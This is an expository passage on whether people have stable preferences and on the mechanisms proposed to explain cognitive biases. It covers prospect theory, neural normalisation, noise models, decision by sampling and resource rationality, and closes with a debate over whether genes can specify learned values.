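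Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer (1997) used a similar method to study attraction and compromise effects. They asked people how their tastes compared with other consumers', and how good the products on a menu were compared with the rest of the market. From these answers they calculated how much an extra product should change a reasonable person's choice. When the participants chose a week later, the effects were somewhat larger than predicted, but inference accounted for most of them.

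### What information does not explain

In the lung cancer study, the framing effect was no smaller among physicians than among patients. Experienced physicians should learn less from the wording of survival statistics, because they already know what is normal. Both wordings also gave complete figures for both treatments, which left little for anyone to infer.

Preference reversals between bets are harder still to explain as learning. The participants know every probability and every prize, and being asked for a price gives them no new information about the bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) argue in *The causes of preference reversal* that people overprice the long shot because they give more weight to the prizes when they state a price than when they choose. This is supported by a 1989 study in which Schkade and Johnson used a computer to record how long people looked at each piece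 of information. People who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the prizes when pricing than when choosing, while the others showed little difference.

Decoy effects give mixed evidence on whether people lack underlying preferences. The information a decoy provides can explain why one worked with quality ratings but not with photographs, since a rating out of ten means little without others to compare it with. But decoys also worked when gambles were described with percentages and not when they were shown as wheels. Information can't explain that difference, because both formats told people the same things about the gambles.

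The experiments by McKenzie and colleagues weaken the sceptical argument that people lack underlying preferences, since some of the best-known reversals happened between conditions that only looked equivalent. They do not claim that people always construct their preferences rationally. The pricing of bets and the road safety problem give the sceptic stronger evidence, because the method of answering changed people's rankings without giving them an obvious reason to change their minds.

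### Whether there is a true preference beneath the errors

These remaining effects might be mistakes that conceal a true preference. Many economists judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, which they cannot do if those preferences change with the wording. A common response, called preference purification, is to treat the inconsistencies as errors and work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly.

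Purification works well for mistakes about facts. If a patient refuses an operation because she has misread a 10% risk of death as 90%, her doctor can correct the figure and ask again. She wanted to live all along, which explains both her refusal and her change of mind.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the method in general because it assumes that a person is a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They consider this model problematic as both psychology and philosophy. One difficulty is that attention, memory and feeling help produce every actual choice, so if we remove their influence as interference, we need another account of where the inner agent's preferences come from.

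In the lung cancer study, the survival and mortality figures describe the same treatments, so a patient who reasons correctly should make the same choice from both. But she cannot work out by logic alone whether a better chance of being alive in five years is worth a 10% risk of dying from the operation. If she chose surgery from one set of figures and radiation from the other, she could become consistent by choosing either treatment both times.

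A defender of purification can give up the idea of an inner agent and ask only that a person's attitudes be consistent. This is a reasonable demand, but people can usually meet it in several ways. The student who chose the safe bet but asked a higher price for the long shot could have raised his price for the safe bet, lowered his price for the long shot, or chosen the long shot instead. He would need to do one of these things to be consistent, but that doesn't show that he already has an exact ranking that an economist could measure.

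The philosopher Daniel Hausman disputed the criticism of purification, and Infante and colleagues answered him in *'On the Econ within'* (2016). The disagreement is partly about policy. A government might try to satisfy people's purified preferences if they exist, but it may do better to help people make their own choices if those preferences don't exist or nobody can find out what they are.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method, which does not require an inner agent. It ranks option A above option B only if the person would never choose B when A is available, however the options are framed. For a patient whose choice depends on the wording, this method gives no ranking of surgery and radiation. It can still rank both above a treatment that she would always refuse. The ranking is incomplete, but an economist can use it without guessing which of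 her conflicting answers was the real one.

### Which preferences are stable

Much of the instability in these experiments concerns trade-offs. People consistently want a better chance of winning and a bigger prize, but how much of one they would give up for the other depends on the question. In the road safety problem, they presumably wanted both to save lives and to save money, but could not settle on a price for a life. In an experiment Slovic published in 1975, people had a steady view of which attribute mattered more, but not of how much more. They adjusted pairs of options until both seemed equally good, and later had to choose between them. People who were really indifferent might have chosen at random, but these people tended to take the option that was better on the more important attribute, such as the typist who made fewer mistakes rather than the faster one.

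The evidence that people lack preferences is weak when one option is better in every respect, or when people know the options well and already have a favourite. Slovic applies the constructive view to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes, surgery or the environment. Here people may start from a convenient number and adjust it, go by the most important attribute, ignore whatever the options have in common, or look for extra reasons to favour one of them. Their method can depend on the wording, the time available and the kind of answer required.

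Knowledge and practice make people less dependent on context. A patient who knows that the standard treatment saves 85% of patients learns little from whether her doctor describes a new one as having 80% survival or 20% mortality. Practice reduced reversals in the experimental markets, but this doesn't show that the traders had a consistent ranking from the start, because practice may create preferences as well as uncover them.

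A constructed preference can also be predictable. The student who priced the long shot higher had no single ranking of the bets, but he contradicted himself in the same way every time, so someone who knew which question he was asked could have predicted his answer. Context effects are therefore compatible with a stable generator if the question is one of its inputs.

Where people construct their preferences, whoever asks the question has some influence over the answer. Economists often use surveys to ask what people would pay to protect a wetland or clean up a river, which few respondents have ever priced. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in 1993 that the designers of such surveys should see themselves as architects, not archaeologists. They should take people through the considerations one at a time and help them build a value they can defend, instead of trying to uncover a price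 that may not exist. The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised a similar issue about informed consent. Doctors have increasingly left difficult decisions to their patients out of respect for the patients' preferences. But if a patient forms her preference while her doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to form it. MacLean thought that doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, which would take a longer and more interactive conversation than usual.

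## Mechanisms proposed to explain many biases at once

*Toward a Synthesis of Cognitive Biases* (Hilbert, 2012) cites a textbook that lists 53 biases and calls the collection a "loose grab bag" with no underlying theory. Researchers have tried to explain much of the list with a single mechanism. They have proposed that people judge outcomes relative to one another, that the brain processes numbers imprecisely, that people compare options with examples from memory, and that people save mental effort.

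### Relative coding

The best-known mechanism is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, a person picks a reference point, usually her present situation, and treats every outcome as a gain or a loss from there. She gives each gain or loss a value and multiplies it by a decision weight, which exaggerates small probabilities and understates large ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that a typical participant valued money roughly as follows:

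value of gaining *x* = *x*^0.88

value of losing *x* = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

The exponent makes each extra dollar count for a little less than the one before, and the factor of 2.25 gives a loss more than twice the weight of an equal gain. Gaining $50 is worth about 31, and gaining $100 about 58. If we leave out the decision weights, a coin flip between gaining $100 and nothing is worth half of 58, or 29, so the person prefers a sure $50. A sure loss of $50 is worth about −70, and a coin flip between losing $100 and losing nothing is worth about −65, so the person prefers to gamble.

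Kahneman and Tversky found this reversal by asking people to imagine two situations. In the first, people received 1,000 Israeli pounds and then chose between another 500 for certain and a 50% chance of another 1,000. 84% took the certain 500. In the second, people received 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. 69% took the gamble. Both situations offered the same final outcomes, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. The theory explains the disease problem in the same way, because "200 people will be saved" makes the reference point a world in which everyone dies. People's tendency to exaggerate small probabilities can explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

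These findings are reliable. Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 experiments in 2020 with about 4,100 people in 19 countries. Twelve of the 13 contrasts they tested matched the theory's predictions, though some were smaller than in the original experiments.

Prospect theory fits less well when people learn the odds from experience. In 2004 Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev offered a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. Of the people who read the odds, 36% gambled, as if they overweighted the 20% chance of getting nothing. Other people learned the odds by pressing buttons and watching the results, and 88% of them gambled. Small samples often miss rare results, which explains part of the difference, but a fixed set of decision weights cannot describe both groups. The theory also takes the reference point as given. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk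 Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) adds that the theory does not explain why the mind would evaluate money in a way that seems to work against the person's interests.

Neuroscientists have proposed an answer to this last question. A neuron can fire only so fast, so it cannot represent a biscuit and a house on the same scale and still distinguish between two biscuits. Sensory neurons deal with a similar problem by dividing their response to one stimulus by the total activity around it. If neurons that represent value do the same, which neuroscientists call divisive normalisation, then

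response to option *i* = *V*ᵢ / (*s* + *V*₁ + *V*₂ + *V*₃ + …)

where *V*ᵢ is the value of option *i* and *s* is a constant. Suppose *s* is 10 and a person is choosing between options worth 60 and 50. If the menu also has an option worth 10, the sum on the bottom is 130 and the responses to the two best options differ by 10/130, or 0.077. If the extra option is worth 40, they differ by 10/160, or 0.063. Since neurons fire somewhat randomly, the smaller gap should lead to more mistakes between the two best options, even though nobody wants the third.

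There is good evidence that the brain codes some values relatively. Srivastava, Vul and Schrater, in *Magnitude-sensitive preference formation*, describe monkey neurons whose response to a juice depended on whether it was the better of the two on offer in that set of trials. They also describe an experiment in which people paid much more to avoid a medium electric shock when the other shocks were mild than when they were severe.

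It is much less certain that people divide in the way the formula requires. Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported in 2013 that both monkeys and people chose less accurately between the two best options when the third was more valuable, as the formula predicts. Chau and colleagues reported the opposite effect in 2014, using a different task. In 2020 Gluth and colleagues repeated the 2013 human experiment and ran a second one with eye tracking, having published their plans in advance. They found no effect of the third option on accuracy in either experiment, although people looked at it more when it was valuable. In 2023 Bavard and Palminteri designed a learning task to compare division with a simpler rule, in which people judge each reward by where it falls between the worst and the best available. Their participants' choices fitted the simpler rule and contradicted division. People therefore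 probably value things relative to the alternatives, but neuroscientists have not established which formula describes how they do so.

### Imprecise processing

Hilbert's proposal starts from errors in memory. He treats memory as a noisy channel, meaning a process that takes in evidence and sometimes puts out something else. Suppose that a person sees an event happen on 90% of occasions, and that her memory swaps 20% of all occasions, recording "happened" as "did not happen" and the reverse. The share of occasions she remembers as "happened" is

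0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

For an event that happens on 10% of occasions, her estimate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Her memory makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate, but a rare event has more absences she can misremember as occurrences than occurrences she can forget, and the reverse is true of a common event. Her random errors therefore consistently pull her estimates toward 50%.

We get the same numbers if she starts with an expectation of 0.5 before seeing the evidence (her prior), and gives the evidence a weight of 0.6 and the prior a weight of 0.4. Then 0.9 becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, and 0.1 becomes 0.26. She overweights small chances, as in prospect theory, without any special attitude to risk.

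Hilbert derives eight known biases from noise of this kind, and the same weight of 0.6 illustrates several of them:

- **Conservatism:** People overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. They do so when judging how often various causes of death occur, for example.
- **Subadditivity:** People judge a whole to be less likely than the sum of its parts. If an event has a probability of 0.6 and consists of three equally likely cases, the person judges the whole at 0.56 and each case at 0.32, which adds up to 0.96.
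- **Illusory correlation:** People associate minorities with rare behaviour. In a 1976 experiment by Hamilton and Gifford, participants read 18 good and 8 bad statements about members of a large group, and 9 good and 4 bad ones about members of a small group. The share of bad statements was the same, 31%. If memory pulls all four numbers towards their average with a weight of 0.6, they become 14.7, 8.7, 9.3 and 6.3, so the bad share is 37% for the large group and 40% for the small one.

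Noise can also produce biases that seem to contradict each other. People's average estimate for events that really have a 90% chance will be below 90%, which looks like underconfidence. But when people say "90%", some of those estimates are high only because of an error, so the events happen less than 90% of the time and the same people look overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed both patterns with one model in 1994.

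Hilbert acknowledges that the proposal has trouble with a classic study in which people estimated how often each letter of the alphabet appears in newspapers. If the noise is symmetric, as most of the earlier computer models assumed, people should overestimate every letter with a frequency below 6.15%, halfway between zero and the 12.3% of the letter E. They instead switched from overestimating to underestimating at 3.85%, the average frequency. Hilbert finds another type of noise that would fit, but he knows of no psychological reason why memory should have it. He also notes that eight biases are a small part of the list, and he claims only that noise is sufficient to produce them. The simple rule above also fails at the extremes, since it assigns a 20% probability to an impossible event.

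Khaw and colleagues apply a similar idea to gambles. When people glance at a cloud of dots, the errors in their estimates grow in proportion to the number of dots. This would happen if the brain stored the logarithm of the number plus an error of constant size. Evidence suggests that people represent written numbers in a similar way when they make quick judgements.

The model describes a choice between a certain amount *C* and a chance *p* of a larger amount *X*. The brain stores log *X* and log *C*, each with a random error whose variance is ν². It knows that these errors occur, so it pulls both amounts towards the sums that experimenters usually offer, whose logarithms have variance σ². The correct strength of the pull depends on

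β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

A precise brain has β close to 1 and hardly adjusts. In general, the ratio of the two amounts shrinks from *X*/*C* to about (*X*/*C*)^β, and the person takes the gamble half the time when

*X*/*C* = (1/*p*)^(1/β)

With β = 0.9 and a coin flip, the right-hand side is 2^1.11, or 2.16. She therefore needs a prize of $21.60 before she will give up a certain $10, although $20 would be fair. She is making the most money she can with an imprecise sense of the amounts, even though she looks averse to risk. If the choice is between losses, the same shrinkage makes the large uncertain loss seem smaller than it is, so she gambles.

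Economists usually explain caution by saying that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this cannot be the reason people refuse small bets. If it were, someone who would refuse a coin flip to lose $100 or win $110, however wealthy they were, would also have to refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin flip for any prize, however large. Imprecision doesn't have this consequence, because the ratio of 2.16 is the same at every scale.

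Khaw and colleagues tested this with 20 students at Columbia University. Each made several hundred choices between a certain amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of up to four times as much. The researchers avoided round numbers so that the students would judge the amounts instead of calculating. Multiplying both amounts by the same factor hardly changed how often students gambled. For 19 of the 20 students, a model with this scale-free property fitted better than one with a separate curve for each certain amount. It also fitted better than standard models that explain caution and randomness with separate parameters.

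In the model, the same source of error makes choices both random and cautious, so people whose choices are more random should also be more cautious. This was true in the experiment and in a replication. In the replication, both tendencies were also correlated with imprecise judgements of number. Other researchers have found that people become more cautious when they do another mental task at the same time. These results are hard to explain if caution is simply a taste.

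Larger stakes are a problem for the model. The students' choice curve for $31.40 was flatter than the others, although fewer students saw that amount. Holt and Laury reported in 2002 that people became more cautious when real prizes rose to hundreds of dollars, which scale-free imprecision does not predict. Khaw and colleagues reply that the ordinary economic reason for caution may begin to matter at such amounts. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) extends the model so that caution can vary with the stakes, and predicts that it will vary more when people price gambles than when they choose between them.

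If imprecision is the cause, people should make the same mistakes in similarly difficult problems that involve no risk. Ryan Oprea tested this in 2024 by describing guaranteed payments in the same complicated way as lotteries. For example, a 10% chance of $25 became a guaranteed payment of one tenth of $25. People overvalued and undervalued these payments in the same pattern as lotteries, which suggests that prospect theory describes difficulty with arithmetic more than attitudes to risk. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues objected in 2025 that many participants had misunderstood the instructions, and that the similarity was much weaker among those who had understood them.

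Noise may be only part of the cause. *Noise and Bias* proposes that people sometimes compare values imprecisely and sometimes use a shortcut, and tests this idea in two experiments.

### Sampling and inference about context

In 2006, Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed decision by sampling, a theory in which people judge an amount by comparing it with others, with no internal scale of value. A person takes a few comparable amounts from memory or the situation and counts how many the new amount exceeds. Suppose she recalls payments of $2, $3, $5, $8, $20 and $100. A prize of $10 exceeds four of them, $30 exceeds five, and $110 exceeds all six, so going from $10 to $30 adds as much value as going from $30 to $110. Each extra dollar counts for less simply because small sums are more common than large ones.

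Stewart and colleagues checked this against payments into and out of British bank accounts. Most payments in both directions were small, which gives a curve like the one in prospect theory. Small payments out were especially common, so a modest loss ranks higher among remembered losses than an equal gain does among remembered gains, and the loss seems larger. Srivastava, Vul and Schrater reach a similar curve from two assumptions, that people prefer more money to less and that they come across large sums less often.

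Decision by sampling predicts that an experimenter can reshape a person's value curve by changing the amounts she has recently seen. Stewart, Reimers and Harris reported this effect in 2015. Supporters and critics of the theory then tested it together (Alempaki and colleagues, 2019). They found the effect again, but they also found it in experiments where the theory predicts none, and it disappeared when they compared choices directly instead of fitting curves to them. Their simulations suggest that the curve-fitting produced the effect. Researchers also dispute the analysis behind a related claim, that changing the range of gains and losses can remove or reverse loss aversion.

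Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, defend ranking for a different reason. They argue that people have no common scale for weighing, say, good research against good teaching, so their choices have to rest on ranks. In one of their examples, a university compares candidate A, who has a citation score of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, with candidate B, who has scores of 40 and 7, so each candidate ranks first on one measure.

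Now suppose candidate C applies, with scores of 30 and 6, and the university gives two points for first place on each measure and one for second. A gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, B gets 1 + 2 = 3, and C gets 0 + 1 = 1. C is worse than B on both measures, yet C's application breaks the tie in B's favour, which is the attraction effect. Walasek and Brown connect such results with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It implies that any reasonable method of combining several rankings of three or more options will sometimes let a third option change the order of the other two, unless one ranking alone determines the result. But people can rank televisions by the sharpness of their pictures as easily as by a quality score, so ranking alone does not explain why decoys failed when people saw photographs.

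In *Learning What to Want*, Srivastava and Schrater (2015) also do without a scale of value. In their model, which they introduced in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, a person remembers which options were available in past situations and which of them turned out to be acceptable. When she sees a new menu, she works out which past situations it resembles, mainly by how many options they share. She then averages how acceptable each option was in those situations, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

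desirability of *x* = Σ P(acceptable | *x*, *c*) P(*x* | *c*) P(*c* | menu) / Σ P(*x* | *c*) P(*c* | menu)

Here *c* stands for a type of situation, and each sum runs over all types. Srivastava and Schrater apply the formula to the diner who changes his order on learning that the restaurant has frog's legs, but their version uses salmon instead of chicken. In cheap restaurants, he has found salmon acceptable 70% of the time and steak 30%, and in good restaurants the figures are reversed. When the menu doesn't include frog's legs, he assumes the restaurant is cheap and orders salmon. If the frog's legs make him 80% sure that it is good, salmon scores 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38 and steak scores 0.62, so he orders steak.

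The attraction effect works the same way. Suppose a shopper has found two products equally acceptable, at 0.5 each, but the first scored 0.9 when she compared it with a poor third product. If she then sees all three together and gives both memories equal weight, the first product rises to 0.7 while the second stays at 0.5. The model predicts that people will return to their original choice when the third product is removed and switch again when it comes back. If the third product had only taught them about the fixed quality of the other two, the change should last. Srivastava and Schrater cite evidence that context effects can recur in this way.

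In the model, a person chooses consistently, as if she had an ordinary utility function, if her experiences of each pair of options agree across situations, those experiences are transitive, and she has seen each option without the other equally often. Laboratory experiments often meet these conditions because every participant sees every option. The conditions may fail outside the laboratory, where poor households, for example, rarely get to choose among luxury goods.

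The formula depends heavily on what we assume about a person's past. Srivastava and Schrater admit that these assumptions produce each context effect, and that the theory only combines the assumptions. Without a record of the person's earlier choices, we can easily invent a history that fits. The model also responds only to which options are on the menu, so it cannot explain why turning the table of options on its side reverses the compromise effect.

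Srivastava and Schrater mention other limits. The model assumes that people judge probabilities correctly, so it cannot explain the Allais paradox. In that paradox, many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, but choose the chance at five million when both options are unlikely to pay. The model also does not cover impatience. Finally, it implies that someone choosing a route to work for the 2,000th time must consult 1,999 memories, although familiar choices take less effort than new ones.

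### Efficient use of limited computation

Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths argue in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) that many biases come from using a limited brain well. A researcher using their method starts with the problem a person has to solve, lists the mental procedures the person could use, and estimates how much time and effort each takes. The researcher then finds the procedure with the highest expected benefit after subtracting that time and effort, compares its predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two do not match.

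Anchoring is an example. Suppose a person starts from a number that is 80 units too high and adjusts it in steps, each of which halves the remaining error. She loses one point for each unit of error in her final answer and six for each step. She takes the first three steps because they save 40, 20 and 10 points. The fourth would save only five, so she stops with her answer still 10 units too high. If she loses 15 points for each step, perhaps because she is in a hurry, she stops when her answer is 20 units too high. This could explain the insufficient adjustment that Lichtenstein and Slovic suspected in the pricing of long shots. Lieder and colleagues have used similar reasoning to explain why people overestimate the chance of extreme events, since it makes sense to think first about the outcomes that matter most.

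A bias may make a judgement more accurate. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that a mind that ignores some of its information can handle uncertainty more efficiently and robustly than one that uses elaborate general methods. This is possible because the average squared error of an estimate is its variance (how much it fluctuates from sample to sample) plus the square of its bias. For example, an unbiased method with a variance of 9 has an average squared error of 9, while a simpler method that is off by 1 on average but has a variance of 4 has an average squared error of 4 + 1 = 5.

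Critics object that resource rationality can fit any bias. In the anchoring example, an answer that is 5, 10 or 20 units off is optimal for some cost per step. A researcher who does not measure the cost separately can always choose a value that fits the bias, and can also change the list of available procedures. Once the costs are fixed, the theory makes predictions, such as that people will be more biased when they have less time. Deadlines increase some biases but weaken the attraction effect. A defender could reply that comparing each option with a decoy is a slow procedure that people drop when they are rushed. That may be true, but then the theory seems compatible with deadlines either strengthening or weakening a bias.

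Resource rationality has more trouble explaining judgements that go in the wrong direction. In a 2020 commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Mandelbaum, Won, Gross and Firestone raised the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier when people lift them. People expect the larger object to be heavier, so a mind that combined this expectation with imprecise evidence, even with little effort, should make the larger one feel heavier. A shortage of time or memory could explain why people move too little towards the right answer, but it does not obviously explain why they move away from it.

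In 2023, Aileen Oeberst and Roland Imhoff proposed that many social biases come from a few basic beliefs, such as "I am good", "I make correct assessments" and "my experience is a reasonable reference", combined with one general habit of processing information so that it agrees with what one already believes. The belief that one is good would lead people to rate themselves above average and take credit for success. The belief that one's own experience is typical would lead them to overestimate how many others share their opinions. One testable prediction is that someone who does not believe she is good will not show the corresponding biases. The proposal does not explain where the beliefs come from, and it explains little about why people may choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected.

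### Whether people who show one bias show others

If a few causes produce most biases, and people differ in how strongly those causes affect them, a person who shows one bias should tend to show the others with the same cause. Chapman, Dean, Ortoleva, Snowberg and Camerer tested this in *Econographics* with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They measured 21 behaviours, including attitudes to risk, overconfidence, patience and generosity, mostly with real money at stake. They then reduced the 21 measures to six components using principal components analysis, which looks for a few combinations of measures that account for as much of the difference between people as possible.

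Six components are a considerable simplification, but they do not match any of the mechanisms above very well. Measures of risk attitude based on the price at which people would sell a gamble fell into a different component from those based on the price they would pay for one. Under prospect theory and most of its rivals, we would expect a single attitude to risk to underlie both. The researchers concluded that no common theory was compatible with all the patterns they found.

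Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman measured 17 biases in another national sample and tested the same people again three years later. Nearly everyone showed several biases. People who showed one bias tended to show others, and people with lower scores on tests of cognitive skill had more of them. This could mean that the biases share a cause, but it could also happen because people who find the questions difficult answer all of them more carelessly.

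In a 2015 study of 243 students, Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov found weaker connections between seven classic biases, including anchoring, hindsight and the reluctance to abandon a bad investment. All of the correlations were below 0.2, so no bias accounted for more than 4% (0.2 squared) of the variance in another. The researchers found two factors but doubted that they were robust.

Imprecise measurement makes the biases look less correlated than they are. An observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.7, which nearly all of the students' tests reached, an observed correlation of 0.2 implies a true one of about 0.29. That raises the shared variance to 8%, but most of the variation in each bias is still unexplained by the others.

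These results count against the idea that people differ along a single scale from rational to irrational. They are weaker evidence against a common mechanism, because correlations can only detect causes that vary from person to person. If everyone's memory swapped 20% of events, this noise would bias everyone equally and produce no correlation. Two people with the same mechanism but different experiences could also have different biases, as decision by sampling predicts.

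### Models fitted to thousands of choices

Another way to test whether a few causes suffice is to measure how much of people's behaviour a simple theory can predict. In 2022, Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan compared the predictions of theories with the best prediction a machine could make from the same data. Prospect theory, with only a few adjustable numbers, captured about 95% of the predictable variation in the prices people put on simple lotteries. But Fudenberg, Gao and Liang later found that the theory can also fit most sets of invented prices quite well, so its success is weaker evidence about how people think than the 95% figure suggests.

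Prospect theory also does less well when the gambles are more varied. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in *Science* what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, with nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks on the choices, restricting some networks to the form of a particular theory. One could learn any value curve and any decision weights, but had to combine them as prospect theory does. This type of model was the most accurate when there was little data, but with the full dataset, networks that could make the value of each gamble depend on the other did better.

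The researchers then looked for a simpler model that did almost as well, and found one with two value curves and two sets of decision weights. The pair of gambles on offer determines how much a person uses each. The theory is still compact, but much of its success comes from the rule for how much to use each, which the model learns from the data without explaining it.

Part of what the networks learned may have been specific to the experiment. Thomas and colleagues showed in 2024 that networks trained on Peterson's online data predicted laboratory choices poorly. The online participants' choices were closer to 50:50 even when one gamble was better in every respect, which suggests that many were paying little attention. A network trained on laboratory data predicted the online choices much better once the researchers added random errors to it.

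Later models cover more kinds of decision. In 2025 Zhu, Peterson and colleagues published a similar analysis of more than 90,000 decisions in some 2,400 two-player games, and found that people reasoned less well about their opponents in more complex games. In the same year Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model further trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised theories in nearly every experiment.

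Liu and Ding then tested whether Centaur understood the tasks by removing the instructions, and reported that it still predicted many choices. It may have relied on patterns in the sequences of answers, such as people's tendency to repeat earlier answers. Such a model gives researchers a useful estimate of how predictable people are, but anyone looking for a small set of causes would still have to find them inside it.

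## Values learned from a few innate rewards

The mechanisms in the previous section don't explain why people value what they do. Prospect theory can explain why someone gambles to avoid losing $100, but not why a parent would give up far more than that for a child. One proposal is that people inherit a small number of rewards, such as pleasure at a sweet taste, and learn nearly everything else they value from experience. Its supporters think the same kind of learning could also explain some biases.

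### Why genes might be unable to specify most values

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that genes cannot directly make people afraid of death. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each person learns the concept of death during her life, and nobody can predict which of her neurons will come to represent it.
2. An innate circuit can respond to a concept only if it connects to the neurons that represent it.
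3. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear.
4. People who fear death must have acquired the fear through simpler innate circuits and learning.

Turner compares genes with engineers who want to train an AI to value trees. After training, the AI's neural network will probably contain something like the concept of a tree. But before training, the engineers can't know where that concept will be, so they can't write a program that finds it and rewards the AI for thinking about trees.

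He thinks the same argument rules out innate circuits that detect when a person is thinking about her family, dealing with someone of higher status, or facing a sunk cost (money or effort she has already spent and can't recover). Genes can still wire a circuit to the senses, because sensory nerve cells are in predictable places. For example, a circuit attached to the retina could detect cute faces and trigger a reward.

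The first premise has some experimental support. In 2000 von Melchner, Pallas and Sur reported that they had redirected nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes, soon after birth, towards the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see using this part, so what a patch of cortex represents depends heavily on the signals it receives.

The general layout of the brain is more predictable. Turner points out that this layout differs a great deal in people who are blind from birth, so an innate circuit connected to the usual location for the concept of a person would miss that concept in them. But in 2020 Ratan Murty and colleagues found that when blind people felt model faces with their fingers, much the same area became active as when other people see faces. The smallest area that a brain scanner can distinguish contains many thousands of neurons, so this finding doesn't refute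 the first premise, but it does mean that the argument depends on how precisely an innate circuit must locate a concept. Turner's personal estimate of the chance that genes have access to several such concepts is between 3% and 8%.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that Turner's reasoning would make it impossible for a spine or a retina to evolve. Genetic variants that build a slightly better organ spread, without the finished organ having to be translated back into genes. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope replied that the difficulty is how a fixed circuit can interact with learned concepts. Pope seems to be right, since a retina can work without locating anything the animal has learned. But Miller's point suggests that natural selection could have produced indirect routes to learned concepts.

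### Indirect routes to learned concepts

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed one such route, which imprinting in birds illustrates. A newly hatched chick follows almost any large object that moves nearby. The object is usually a parent, so the chick learns what its parent looks like and later follows only that bird. The innate circuit attaches the chick to a particular hen even though it is too simple to recognise one. The method fails if something else moves past at the right time, so a chick can imprint on a human or even a glider. Cannell explains sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy in a similar way, but derives the fear of death from a general drive for influence over one's own future.

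Turner replied that imprinting relies on what the chick sees and hears, so its innate circuit never has to find a learned concept. He also couldn't think of a simple signal that would reliably accompany the thought "this person is cheating me".

The imprinting reply preserves Turner's argument but makes it less important, because sensory signals can lead to quite specific values. In 2007 Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides found that, among people with older siblings, those who had lived with them for more years helped them more and felt more disgust at the idea of sex with them. An innate circuit may respond to years of living in the same household, even though it cannot recognise a brother. If there are dozens of such cues, people could inherit many detailed values without any circuit that detects an abstract concept.

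Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggested another route. Animals sought food and avoided danger long before they had a cortex, so they already had control systems for hunger, fear and mating. When the cortex evolved, these systems could influence it through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The cortex learns to predict bodily signals along with everything else, which connects its concepts to the older systems. Kulveit notes that merely thinking about a threatening person with a weapon can cause the bodily reactions of fear.

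Turner agreed that older control systems matter but asked for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts. The weapon example shows that a learned thought can trigger an innate reaction, but not that genes determined which thought would trigger it. A person who had never heard of guns would presumably not react to one.

### Heritable values

Miller's main objection comes from behaviour genetics, which studies how far genetic differences account for differences between people. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation in a population that genetic differences account for. It doesn't measure how innate the trait is. Genes give nearly everyone two feet, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because most people with fewer lost one through an accident or another cause unrelated to genes.

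Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half as much of their genetic variation. Suppose identical twins' scores on some measure correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.4. A simple estimate of heritability is twice the difference, 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4. Shared upbringing accounts for 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 of the variation, and everything else, including measurement error, accounts for the remaining 0.4. The method assumes that the surroundings that affect the trait are no more similar for identical twins than for fraternal twins. If they are more similar, the method overestimates heritability.

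A 2015 meta-analysis by Polderman and colleagues found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits. Estimates for values vary more. Alford, Funk and Hibbing reported in 2005 that genetic differences accounted for 43% of the variation in political conservatism among American twins, and shared upbringing for 22%. The figures for party identification were 14% and 41%. Genes may therefore affect people's general outlook more than which party they identify with.

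Heritability can also increase with age. In 2005, Koenig and colleagues estimated that the heritability of religiousness among male twins was 12% in adolescence and 44% in adulthood, while the contribution of shared upbringing fell from 56% to 18%. The men described their adolescence from memory, so the earlier figures are less certain. Miller argues that if people inherited only a few simple rewards and learned everything else, genes should influence them less as they grow up.

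Pope replied that he expects genes to explain about half of the variation in people's values, and that his theory concerns how genes influence values, not how much. People with different innate rewards could learn different values from the same experiences. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, adds that such people should become more different over time, because adults have more chances to find ways of living that suit them.

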